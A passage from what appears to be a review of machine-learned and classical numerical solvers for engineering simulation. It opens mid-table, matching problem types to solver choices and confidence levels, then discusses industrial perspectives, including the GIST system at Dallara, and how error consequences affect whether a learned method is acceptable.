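|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate simulation | Classical solver | Rarely justified | Low |
| Many similar problems | Reduced-order model, if a few parameters describe the problem | Neural operator, if there are enough uses to repay its cost | Moderate |
| Equation with many variables | Depends on the problem | PINN or a similar method | Moderate to low |
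| Complicated shapes | Finite elements | Operator designed for varying shapes | Moderate to low |
| Long unsteady or chaotic flow | Classical solver | Rollout network or hybrid, after long tests | Moderate to low |
| Unknown properties to infer from measurements | Adjoint method | PINN with independent validation | Moderate |
| Shocks, or strict conservation | Finite volumes | Learned component inside a conservative solver | Low to moderate |

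In this scheme, engineers first establish whether solved examples exist or a trusted solver can produce them. They then consider how many problems they need to solve. If certification is required, any learned method must meet a higher standard of evidence.

Industrial users weigh some of these points differently. Huang and colleagues want comparisons at equal accuracy, but Ren and colleagues care more about ranking designs correctly than about the error in each drag value. They also include the hours engineers spend repairing geometry and waiting for results, which a break-even count based on computing time leaves out. The review has at most moderate confidence in learned solvers for complicated shapes, but Thumiger and colleagues consider GIST ready for immediate productive use at Dallara.

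Much of this disagreement comes from sorting cases by type of equation instead of by the consequences of an error. Early screening of a car design and the final check of its drag both fall under "complicated shapes", but a mistake in screening can be corrected later with a solver, while one in the final check may not be. Moderate or even low confidence can be acceptable for screening if the team checks its finalists and some of its rejects. Thumiger and colleagues aim to speed up design and do not propose to replace classical solvers entirely.
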